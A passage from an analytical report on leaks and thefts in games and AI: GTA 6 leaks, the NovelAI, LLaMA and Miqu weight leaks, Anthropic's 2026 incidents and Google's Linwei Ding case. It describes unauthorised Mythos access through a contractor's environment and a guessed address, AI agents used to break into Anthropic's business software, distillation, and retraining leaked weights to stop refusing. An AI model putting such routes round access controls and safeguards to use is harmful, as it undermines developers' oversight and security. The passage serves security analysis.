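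These are Rockstar's own estimates, and the $3.79 billion is what customers spent, including the share that shops and console makers keep. IBTimes Australia's *GTA 6 Sales Smash Records With $3.79 Billion on Day One* (2026) cites Forbes as saying it was unclear whether the total included preorders. It probably did. The game cost $80 or $100 in the United States, so 32.5 million copies would have brought in roughly $2.6 billion to $3.3 billion. If the $3.79 billion came on top of that, Rockstar would have needed to sell around 40 million more copies in a single day. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated revenue before release at $2.36 billion, which also fits better with a total that includes preorders.

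Even on the lower estimate, a large loss from the leaks seems unlikely. Take-Two's chief executive said in November that preorders had been well above expectations, although CyberLeek had by then spent more than two months publishing footage and telling people not to preorder. Some customers had ordered before CyberLeek appeared, because Rockstar began taking preorders in June. Daily sales from before and after 18 August would be better evidence, and Take-Two presumably has them.

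A company's share price reflects too many things for the five-day fall in Take-Two's shares to show what the leaks cost, although investors may well have been worried about them. The day after launch, the shares stood at $210, lower than in August, even though the game had just broken sales records. They had lost about 18% since the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *TTWO Stock Gains As Grand Theft Auto VI Retail Sales Touch $3.8B*. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, also fell more than 5% on the day after launch, for reasons unrelated to CyberLeek.

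Some observers had predicted strong sales. Michael Pachter, a games industry analyst, told the Los Angeles Times during the August leaks that the game would break every record. Sanjay Madhav, who teaches technology at the University of Southern California, reasoned that someone who has watched a leaked film may not want to see it again, but someone who has watched a clip of a game still hasn't played it. He did not expect a noticeable effect on sales unless the leakers released the playable build for download.

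CyberLeek eventually did that, but too late to affect launch sales. Any damage is more likely to come when Rockstar releases the PC version, for which it has not announced a date, because some people who would have bought it may already be playing the leaked one. Even then the loss may be modest, because analysts expect the new game's online mode to earn money for years, and Rockstar can block pirated copies from its servers.

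*Half-Life 2* is a closer test of Madhav's exception, since a playable version leaked a year before the game came out, and the game still sold well. But that version was incomplete, and people had slower internet connections in 2003. A polished build of a short game, leaked a month before release, might do more harm.

Both games were also among the most eagerly awaited of their time, which is partly why people stole them. A small studio with an unknown game might suffer more if players first saw a broken prototype, or it might benefit from the attention. These two leaks aren't evidence for either outcome, because both games were going to sell millions of copies anyway.

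The direct costs are easier to find. The 2022 attack cost Rockstar $5 million, a little over 0.1% of what customers had spent on the game by the end of launch day. The game was also delayed from autumn 2025 to May 2026 and then to November. IBTimes Australia lists those delays without connecting them to the theft. The theft seems unlikely to have caused them, since three years would be a long time for a studio to take to recover.

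### Harm to staff

The evidence of harm to developers is less precise but more consistent. Rockstar called the 2026 leaks "heartbreaking", though a company has an obvious reason to say that about a theft. Stop Killing Games, which had no reason to defend a big publisher, also sympathised with Rockstar's developers for facing another leak just before their own preview. Some of them had spent years preparing scenes that the public first saw as badly framed clips on a protest website.

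Record sales do not make up for this. The owners and perhaps some of the staff share in the money, but good reviews four years later can't easily compensate a developer whose unfinished work millions of people have mocked. Insomniac's staff had a more lasting problem, because their private information may be useful to a fraudster for as long as it stays accurate, whereas a leaked build loses most of its importance when the finished game comes out.

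Uber's employees also suffered from Kurtaj's hacking in a small way, as he sent them a lewd image after breaking in.

Security measures can also burden staff. Rockstar's developers lost the option of working at home because of a theft that almost none of them had any part in, and another leak followed anyway. If CyberLeek got the build from an outside company, the ban on working at home could not have prevented that leak.

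## Three trained models that leaked: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Trained AI models have leaked in much the same ways as games. NovelAI's image models leaked in 2022, probably through an intrusion. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and a public download link appeared about a week after the model was announced. In January 2024 a customer's employee published a model from the French developer Mistral. Each time, strangers obtained the weights and could run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission.

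### NovelAI's image models, 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures with AI. Its owner, the American company Anlatan, added the picture generator on 3 October 2022, according to iiab.live's *NovelAI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Anlatan made the image model by taking Stable Diffusion, an image generator already available to outsiders, and training it further on anime-style pictures.

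Within two months, Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a takedown notice, sworn under penalty of perjury, about a repository with links to its leaked software. Anlatan said the same user had already distributed "our model and development code" once. The repository also contained part of the system that ran NovelAI's service, which Anlatan said came from a private repository that the user had no permission to access. Anlatan listed 23 further copies under other people's accounts. The word "lowvram" in the repository's name suggests that it was meant for graphics cards with little memory, the kind many people have at home.

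Like the notice Apple sent over iBoot, Anlatan's notice is good evidence that the files were real, but Anlatan did not explain how they got out. An intruder is the obvious suspect, though an employee could also have copied them. The user in the notice may only have passed on what someone else took.

Anlatan apparently pursued copies elsewhere too. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, a user quoted a notice to Google about NovelAI's "leaked checkpoint" files (saved copies of a model's weights). The quote appears in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion on the page of a later image model, Anything v3.0. The user claimed that this model's publisher had confessed to copyright infringement. Another user replied that NovelAI had itself taken artists' work to train its model.

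An angry discussion thread isn't proof of where Anything v3.0 came from, but it points to a problem that Nintendo and Valve had to a lesser degree. Anyone with a model's weights can train it further or blend it with another model, which produces a new file with different numbers. Anlatan could easily recognise an exact copy of its checkpoint, but proving that somebody else's model descended from it would have been much harder.

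### Why LLaMA leaked within a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, or weights. On standard tests, the models matched or beat much larger ones such as OpenAI's GPT-3, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

Most researchers could not afford to train such a model. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that their lack of access was holding back work on problems such as bias and false statements, so Meta invited universities, governments, civil-society groups and industry labs to apply for copies. It promised to judge each application individually, and its licence banned commercial use.

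The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that someone posted a download link for LLaMA on 4chan on Friday 3 March, a week after Meta announced the model. The link was a torrent, which lets people download a large file from each other's computers instead of a central server. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its approach struck the right balance (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Its statement does not make clear whether an approved researcher broke the rules or someone lied to get approval. Either way, this was a partner exposure, because Meta had handed over the copy itself. Meta also sent takedown requests, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the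 weights.

With so many recipients, a leak was likely even if nearly all of them were honest. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1% with ten recipients, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. These figures are only illustrative, since Meta has not said in its announcements how many people it approved. It had received more than 100,000 requests by July, but some must have come after the leak.

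Meta may also have checked applicants only lightly. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that many Reddit users said Meta had given them access without asking much. These users are not a representative sample of applicants, but their comments fit with how fast the link appeared.

Meta could have kept the weights and let researchers query the model over the internet. That would have prevented this kind of leak, but it would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage, such as examining the model's internal workings or retraining it. As a compromise, Meta could have let researchers run their experiments on its own computers, which costs more and requires someone to check what leaves those computers.

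### What people built with it

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which is a long download but fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running the model was harder, because a computer needs to hold most of the parameters in fast memory at once.

Hobbyists quickly found ways around this. One is quantisation, which stores each number in the model less precisely, like rounding 3.14159 to 3.1. The model takes up less space but usually gets slightly worse. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, people soon had the 65-billion-parameter model running on a single data-centre chip and the 13-billion-parameter one on a MacBook Pro.

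Mondaq also mentions Alpaca, a version of LLaMA by Stanford researchers that could run on a phone. But Stanford got its copy of LLaMA from Meta, so Alpaca is an example of the official programme working as intended. The leak mattered more for everyone else, and VentureBeat credited it, rather than Meta's release, with first giving developers worldwide full access to a model of this quality.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. In fact, anyone could download it, but he had a point about the licence, which stopped law-abiding companies from building products on LLaMA and would not deter a fraudster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, feared that as more models with unknown abilities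 spread, someone would eventually discover a dangerous one.

### The senators' letter and Meta's answer

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and said Meta should have known LLaMA would spread. They accused it of releasing a powerful tool without any meaningful assessment of the risks.

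The senators offered little evidence of actual harm. They cited people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford taking Alpaca offline soon after its release because of wrong and troubling answers. They also said that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA would write it. But even if Meta had trained LLaMA to refuse, people with the weights could have trained it to stop refusing.

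They asked Meta questions that were better than their examples: how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent copying, and whether it had considered giving access through an online interface or its own restricted environment. They gave Meta nine days to answer.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. On a podcast that month, he defended openness by arguing that current models were still limited, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. He accepted that companies would have to reconsider if they came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

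Outside researchers made a similar case. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, acknowledged to VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the biggest commercial models, and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model than LLaMA. He concluded that LLaMA had made little difference to how fast such models spread. That may be true over a year or so, but in March the Emirati model was not yet available, and LLaMA was the most powerful language model the public could download.

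On 18 July 2023 Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, free for research and most businesses. Meta (2023) argued that this was safer, because thousands of outside developers could find problems and help fix them. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Users had to accept a list of forbidden uses, which Axios thought would be hard to enforce (*Meta's double-headed Llama*, 2023).

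The leak may have pushed Meta to release Llama 2 openly, since it had shown that developers wanted the model and had removed much of the point of vetting them. But Meta had been giving away software for years, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success, so it might well have released Llama 2 openly anyway. After the open release, Meta no longer had to worry about this kind of leak. A developer that lives by selling access to its models would put its income at risk by doing the same.

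### Miqu, 2024

Mistral, a young company in Paris, gave away some of its models and kept others for paying customers. On about 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. It did very well on common tests. On one, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, according to VentureBeat.

People quickly suspected that the model was Mistral's. The instructions for using it described the same format as Mistral's own, and "Miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantised". Some thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company had previously released a model by posting a torrent with little explanation.

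Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had published a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", but also that it was for a few selected customers.

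Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to take the model down. Leaving it up was probably sensible, because copies were already circulating, Mistral said it had made good progress since, and the company depended on the goodwill of the sort of people who were downloading Miqu.

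Many commenters on Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* were delighted with his reply. Several asked him to publish the original, more precise weights as well, since the model had already leaked. One commenter was furious at these requests and pointed out that the model was stolen and that Mistral might have had good reasons not to release it.

### What the watermark could and could not do

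A watermark in a model can be a set of tiny changes to the weights or an unusual answer to a secret question. Mensch did not say which kind Mistral had used, or whether each customer's copy had its own mark. If all of Mistral's customers had received the same mark, it could have proved only that Miqu came from Mistral, which people had already guessed from the prompt format.

Mensch knew within days that the leak came from a customer's employee, which would be consistent with each customer's copy having its own watermark. But he never said that the watermark had led him there. With only a few customers to check, Mistral could have found the source by asking them, or the employee might have confessed.

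The watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. Someone who changes the weights before publishing them might also damage the watermark. One commenter on Hugging Face wondered whether the leaker had escaped it by quantising the model, and another replied that Mistral had shared the model already quantised. Other users had since converted the file back to the more precise format several times, which made the model easier to train further but could not restore the detail that Mistral had removed by rounding the weights.

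Nobody in the thread knew whether the watermark had survived these conversions. Mistral could examine the original upload to find the first leaker, but the watermark's survival would matter if the company wanted to prove a year later that a competitor had built a product on Miqu. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes making watermarks that survive such changes as an open problem. It also mentions research into recognising, without a watermark, that one model was derived from another, which might have helped Anlatan.

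### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

Surprisingly, the same report, which Bengio and colleagues prepared with help from more than 100 experts, states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". The last of these three leaks had happened nearly two years earlier.

Bengio and colleagues write about "theft or leakage", so they seem to treat the two as separate. LLaMA and Miqu were leaks in this sense, because Meta and Mistral had each given a copy to someone who was allowed to have it, and the copy then spread against their wishes without anyone breaking into either company. Theft in this sense means taking weights from a place where the thief has no right to be, which excludes a recipient who breaks a promise. Plenty of people, like the angry commenter, would still call it theft when a customer's employee publishes a company's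 private files.

The NovelAI leak is harder to explain away. If an intruder copied the model from Anlatan's private repository, that was theft by almost any definition. One could argue that nobody had confirmed the theft, because Anlatan's notice shows that people were distributing the model without permission but not that anyone broke in. That seems a rather technical defence, and I doubt the writers had it in mind.

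More likely they were thinking of a different kind of model. Their report is about general-purpose AI, and its passage on security discusses closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's anime picture generator, adapted from Stable Diffusion, is very different from those. The sentence is best read as the narrower claim that nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a leading AI developer in which the thief copied the weights of a general-purpose model. None of the three leaks contradicts that claim, though it does not cover thefts that stayed secret.

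Several serious breaches affected AI companies in 2026, but none is a confirmed theft of weights on the evidence described here. A hacker broke into the music generator Suno and exposed its source code and customer data, according to OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents. Thieves also took code from Mistral. Fortune (2026) reported that a group had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, apparently through a supplier, but using a model through someone else's login does not give a person its weights. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still discussed weight theft as a risk facing AI companies.

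Another entry in the database, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), does use the word "theft". It concerns Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. This sounds like distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities, and which doesn't require the other model's weights. A definition of model theft broad enough to include this case would surely include Miqu too, which would make the claim about December 2025 false.

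## Anthropic in 2026: exposed drafts, published code and unauthorised access

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had four security incidents between March and October 2026. It twice published internal files by mistake. Then a small group used one of its restricted models without permission, and in the autumn a security firm gained access to its internal messages. Nobody has reported that any model weights were taken, but outsiders obtained a draft announcement, half a million lines of source code and some employees' salaries.

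### The draft announcement

On Thursday 26 March, journalists told Anthropic that strangers could read unpublished files from its website. Fortune (2026) reported that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had found and reviewed the files. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages.

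The files were in Anthropic's content management system, the software its staff used to write and publish web pages. The system kept everything for the site in one central store that required no login. Ordinary visitors saw only the finished pages, but anyone with some technical knowledge could query the store directly and retrieve drafts too. A second Fortune article that day (2026) traced the problem to a default setting that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private. Staff had not done this for some files.

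Many of the 3,000 files may have been harmless, since the store also held logos and other graphics. The most important file was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, which Anthropic called both Mythos and Capybara. According to Fortune (2026), the draft described unprecedented cybersecurity risks from the model.

Anthropic cut off public access to the store after the journalists' call and blamed "human error" in the system's configuration, as Fortune reported. That is fair, but files were public by default, which made such an error very likely. Even if employees remembered to change the setting 99 times out of 100, about 30 of every 3,000 confidential files would be open to anyone. If files were private by default, a forgetful employee would leave a finished blog post hidden, and a colleague would soon notice.

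It is unclear how long the files had been open or whether anyone else had copied them. Anthropic announced the model in April, so its main loss was probably the chance to introduce the model in its own words, much as Rockstar lost the chance to reveal its new heroine as a surprise.

### The code of Claude Code

Five days later Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets developers hand programming work to Claude. Developers install it from npm, a public registry of software packages. The program does not contain the model, which runs on other computers, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Claude Code source code was exposed through an npm packaging mistake* confirms that the exposure did not include Claude's weights.

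Companies that want to keep their source code private normally run it through a bundler before release. This tool packs the code into a compact form that computers can run but people struggle to read. A variable called "remainingBudget" might become "a". Because this also makes crashes harder for the company's own programmers to trace, the bundler can produce a source map, a file that links the packed code back to the original. The map is meant to stay inside the company, but Anthropic included it in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, rather as the makers of *Actua Soccer* had put their source code on a magazine's demo disc thirty years earlier.

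Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the debugging file pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. If so, the archive must also have been open to people without a login, which would be a second mistake. Either keeping the debugging file out of the package or locking the archive would then have prevented the leak.

A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the map on 31 March and announced it on X in a post seen by millions of people, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* dates the package's release to 30 March. Anthropic withdrew it promptly, so the official copy was available for perhaps a day or two. By the time Anthropic removed it, GitHub users had made more than 40,000 forks, which are copies of a project under their own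 accounts.

Fortune gave Anthropic a chance to close the website's file store before the public knew about it, while Shou's post alerted the company and the public at the same time. That probably explains much of the difference in how far the two sets of files spread, though programmers also had more reason to want a working tool's code than web graphics.

Anthropic described the leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The description is accurate, since nobody had broken in, but the distinction matters more to customers than to Anthropic's competitors, who could read the code either way.

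A model like Claude only produces text, so a program such as Claude Code has to control what instructions and files it receives and what happens to its answers. Engineers who read the code quickly worked out how Anthropic had solved these problems and found signs of possible future features named Kairos and autoDream. They also found an Undercover Mode, which, according to BeyondMachines, was meant to stop Claude from revealing internal codenames when Anthropic's employees worked on public projects.

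Takedown notices were a poor remedy for this, since copyright does not stop a rival from learning a useful technique and writing its own version of the code. The notices also seem to have gone wrong. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) counts a "massive copyright takedown error" as the company's third major incident of the period, after the exposed drafts and the published code. NovelAI's owner could list 23 copies of its leaked software individually, but a company facing 40,000 has to rely on broader requests, which can easily catch legitimate projects.

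BeyondMachines also reports that, according to users who looked into it, an earlier version of Claude Code was released with a similar source map in February 2025. If they are right, Anthropic had more than a year to add an automatic check to block publication of any package containing a source map. After the 2026 leak, Anthropic said it was introducing measures to prevent another.

### A contractor and a guessed address

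Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected companies and non-profits, because the model was good at both finding and exploiting software flaws. The same day, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisals.

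One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group guessed the model's web address and used the contractor's environment to reach it. An unpublished address is a weak barrier because companies tend to name things predictably. If the published accounts are right, Anthropic or its contractor had checked whether people were allowed into the environment but not whether they were cleared to use Mythos.

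The guess was easier because of an earlier theft. Fortune, retelling Bloomberg's report, said that the group drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models. The hacking group Lapsus$ had claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for auction. Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* repeats the group's inventory:

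- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte database of users, with CVs and social security numbers
- roughly three terabytes of recorded job interviews and identity documents
- internal Slack messages, passwords and access keys.

The blog is a weak source, and a thief running an auction has every reason to exaggerate what is for sale. Only a tiny part of such a haul would have helped anyone find Mythos. Someone at Mercor reviewing the stolen files to decide which clients to warn could easily have overlooked a few old web addresses, and Anthropic could not have changed its habits in response without knowing that the addresses had leaked.

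The link to Mercor seems to come from Bloomberg's reporting alone. It is plausible, but a member of the group who already worked for a contractor might have learned Anthropic's habits from that job instead.

Anthropic said on 22 April that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment. That wording suggests that Anthropic had learned of the problem from the press. The company had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Fortune reported that the group had used the model continually since its release and still had access.

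The group apparently did little harm. Tom's Hardware reported that its members used Mythos only for simple tasks, such as creating websites, and did not ask it about cybersecurity. This account presumably came from the group or someone close to it. Simple tasks would also have been less likely to attract attention.

### Using a model and possessing its weights

The April incident was a partner exposure, but unlike the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, it did not give users the model's weights. Mythos Preview runs on computers operated by the developer or its cloud host, which send back only text. If the developer closes an account, the user has no copy of the model to run.

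Under this arrangement, the developer can record requests, refuse some of them, limit how many a customer makes, and correct a fault in the model for every user at once. Someone with a copy of the weights is not bound by these controls. They can run the model in private for as long as they like, train it to answer requests it used to refuse, and give copies to other people. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA from the people who had downloaded it in 2023, whereas Anthropic could shut the group out of Mythos once it found the accounts it was using.

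But Anthropic could cut the group off only after discovering them. Intruders can go unnoticed for weeks, and a determined attacker might need less time than that. For some kinds of misuse, access to a model can be nearly as dangerous as having a copy of it. If the group had wanted Mythos to find a flaw in a bank's software, one good answer could have been enough, and they would still have had that answer after the account was closed.

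For people without much money, access to a model may be more useful than a copy of its weights. A large modern model needs many expensive chips to run at a reasonable speed, so a group of friends on Discord probably couldn't have done much with the weights of Mythos alone. Through the contractor, they could use the model on somebody else's computers. A government or a large company can afford the chips and has more reason to want a copy that nobody else can monitor or switch off.

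Someone with access to a model can also use it to make an approximate copy through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This takes a very large number of answers, and nothing in the reports suggests that this group was collecting them.

### Cathedral and the Slack messages

The last incident began with Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers who find and report security flaws. In early October, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up only a few months old, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October, after seeing Cathedral's report.

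Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed. They then set AI agents to work on other companies' business software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. In less than 12 hours, the agents found flaws that gave access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. Headlines tended to mention the 12 hours but leave out the earlier days of failed attempts. Cathedral told the software makers about the flaws but did not name the companies publicly.

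Anthropic gave a narrower account, confirming that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or any model weights. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had exploited those flaws.

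The two accounts are compatible on most points. Slack could well count as an IT system, and Cathedral does not seem to have claimed to have obtained any code or weights, which it would have had good reason to publicise. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) suggests that a frightening report is its best advertising.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree mainly about Cathedral's conduct and how much the incident matters. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, whereas Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. The incident's importance depends largely on what was in the Slack messages, which neither side has described in any detail. The description "messages about advanced models"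 would fit both a discussion of which training method worked, which could be very useful to a competitor, and a discussion of the launch date, which would be much less useful.

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI company Cognition, examined the findings at the Post's request. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better, but he also called such connections a problem for the whole industry. A senior official in the Trump administration worried that if a new company run by "a bunch of kids" could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* objected to that description, since one of the founders had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. The government is not a neutral judge, because three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral. Still, the official's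 reasoning is reasonably sound, because a foreign intelligence service would have more time than Cathedral took and would not tell Anthropic what it had found.

Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, and that it had shut off access "the same day". It is unclear whether that means the day of the first alarm or the day of the report. Shutting off access on the day of the alarm would be a good response to an intruder, but if Anthropic did so only on the day of the report, it had noticed something odd and left access open until Cathedral explained it.

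### What the security commitments leave out

Anthropic's published security commitments focus on preventing the theft of model weights, so none of the four incidents clearly broke them. Infobae describes each AI developer as two companies. One builds the models behind heavy security, and the other pays salaries, sells licences and uses Slack and the same tools as any ordinary business. The intruders got in through the second.

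The description fits Cathedral's break-in well, but it overstates the separation. The people who build the models use Slack too, and their messages may include the algorithmic insights behind the next model. Claude Code's code was even more central to Anthropic's business, and people could read it without breaking in. A promise about weights would not cover either, and might not cover a stranger's use of Mythos.

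Anthropic has been more open with investors about the wider danger. Its October IPO filing warns that hackers could obtain information about its models, finances and other intellectual property. It mentions foreign states, employees pressured to share secrets, and impostors who take a job under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But such warnings don't commit the company to any action, and companies include them partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't told. The threats in CBS News' summary also all involve people with bad intentions, whereas both March leaks started with an honest mistake.

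On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported progress in securing the company's own systems. The total is hard to interpret because an "issue" could be anything from an out-of-date program on a laptop to a flaw that allows unauthorised access to the code repository. It would be more informative alongside the number of serious issues Anthropic had found but not yet fixed.

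## OpenAI, Google and Mistral: spying, insiders and stolen code

The people who found Anthropic's leaks in 2026 reported them or made them public, but someone who takes a company's know-how for their own use has no reason to do either. An engineer at Google copied confidential files for almost a year, and the company discovered the full extent of the copying only because an outsider tipped it off. OpenAI kept a break-in from the public until a newspaper reported it.

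### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs AI chips in its data centres, so he was allowed to read confidential documents about the software and the chips. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded such material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

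The documents described Google's own AI chip, the TPU, and the systems it had built around GPUs, chips it bought from another company. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer and, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a network card that lets the machines exchange data quickly. Ding had taken part of the knowledge a company needs to build the machines that train a model, but the documents did not include a trained model.

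The US Department of Justice counted more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in February 2025. By the trial, prosecutors described over 14,000 pages, of which 2,425 allegedly contained trade secrets, according to the news site The Wire China.

Ding wanted a better career, and in June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell the kind of supercomputer software he had worked on at Google. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. The distinction is real, since engineers keep their experience when they change employers, but Ding still worked at Google and was also taking the documents.

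It is unclear how much the trade secrets helped Ding. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to rebuild Google's system. One Chinese investment firm turned down Rongshu's project partly because its technical plans lacked detail. But Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he planned to move to China, so he may have run out of time to use them.

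### How Google missed it

Google had most of the usual controls. The indictment lists guards, cameras, two-factor login, limits on who could read sensitive documents, and software that monitored and logged file transfers. At trial, the defence argued that many employees and contractors could read the documents anyway, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). But tighter limits would not have stopped Ding from reading what he needed for his work.

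The monitoring software relied partly on labels, such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. Ding had copied text and screenshots into his own notes, which lacked those labels. A Google security employee testified that this made the uploads harder to spot. Google also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices, so a filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would give investigators 600 false alarms a day.

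Another Google safeguard was supposed to raise an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else. Before a trip to China in late 2023, Ding gave his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it now and then. This should have set off the alert, but Google did not notice the mismatch. The intern said colleagues often swiped each other's badges after Google began requiring people to come to the office, so investigators may have been used to odd badge records.

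Google caught Ding once, in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google already had evidence of his earlier uploads in its logs, but it apparently did not look back far enough.

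Three weeks later, someone told Google that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. Google then searched his network history and found his other uploads, just over 19 months after the first one. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

Ding barely hid what he was doing. One of his slides in Beijing described replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform. A thief who didn't mention Google might have left the country before anyone checked the logs.

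### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

That description is out of date because on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but let the trade-secret ones stand, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding had meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

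On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Most reports put the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding's sentence is shorter than the 18 months Pokora received for his part in the Xbox thefts.

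Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). They included his own company, Zhisuan. The sanctions probably did it little harm, since his lawyers had already told the court that it was defunct (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

### The break-in that OpenAI did not announce

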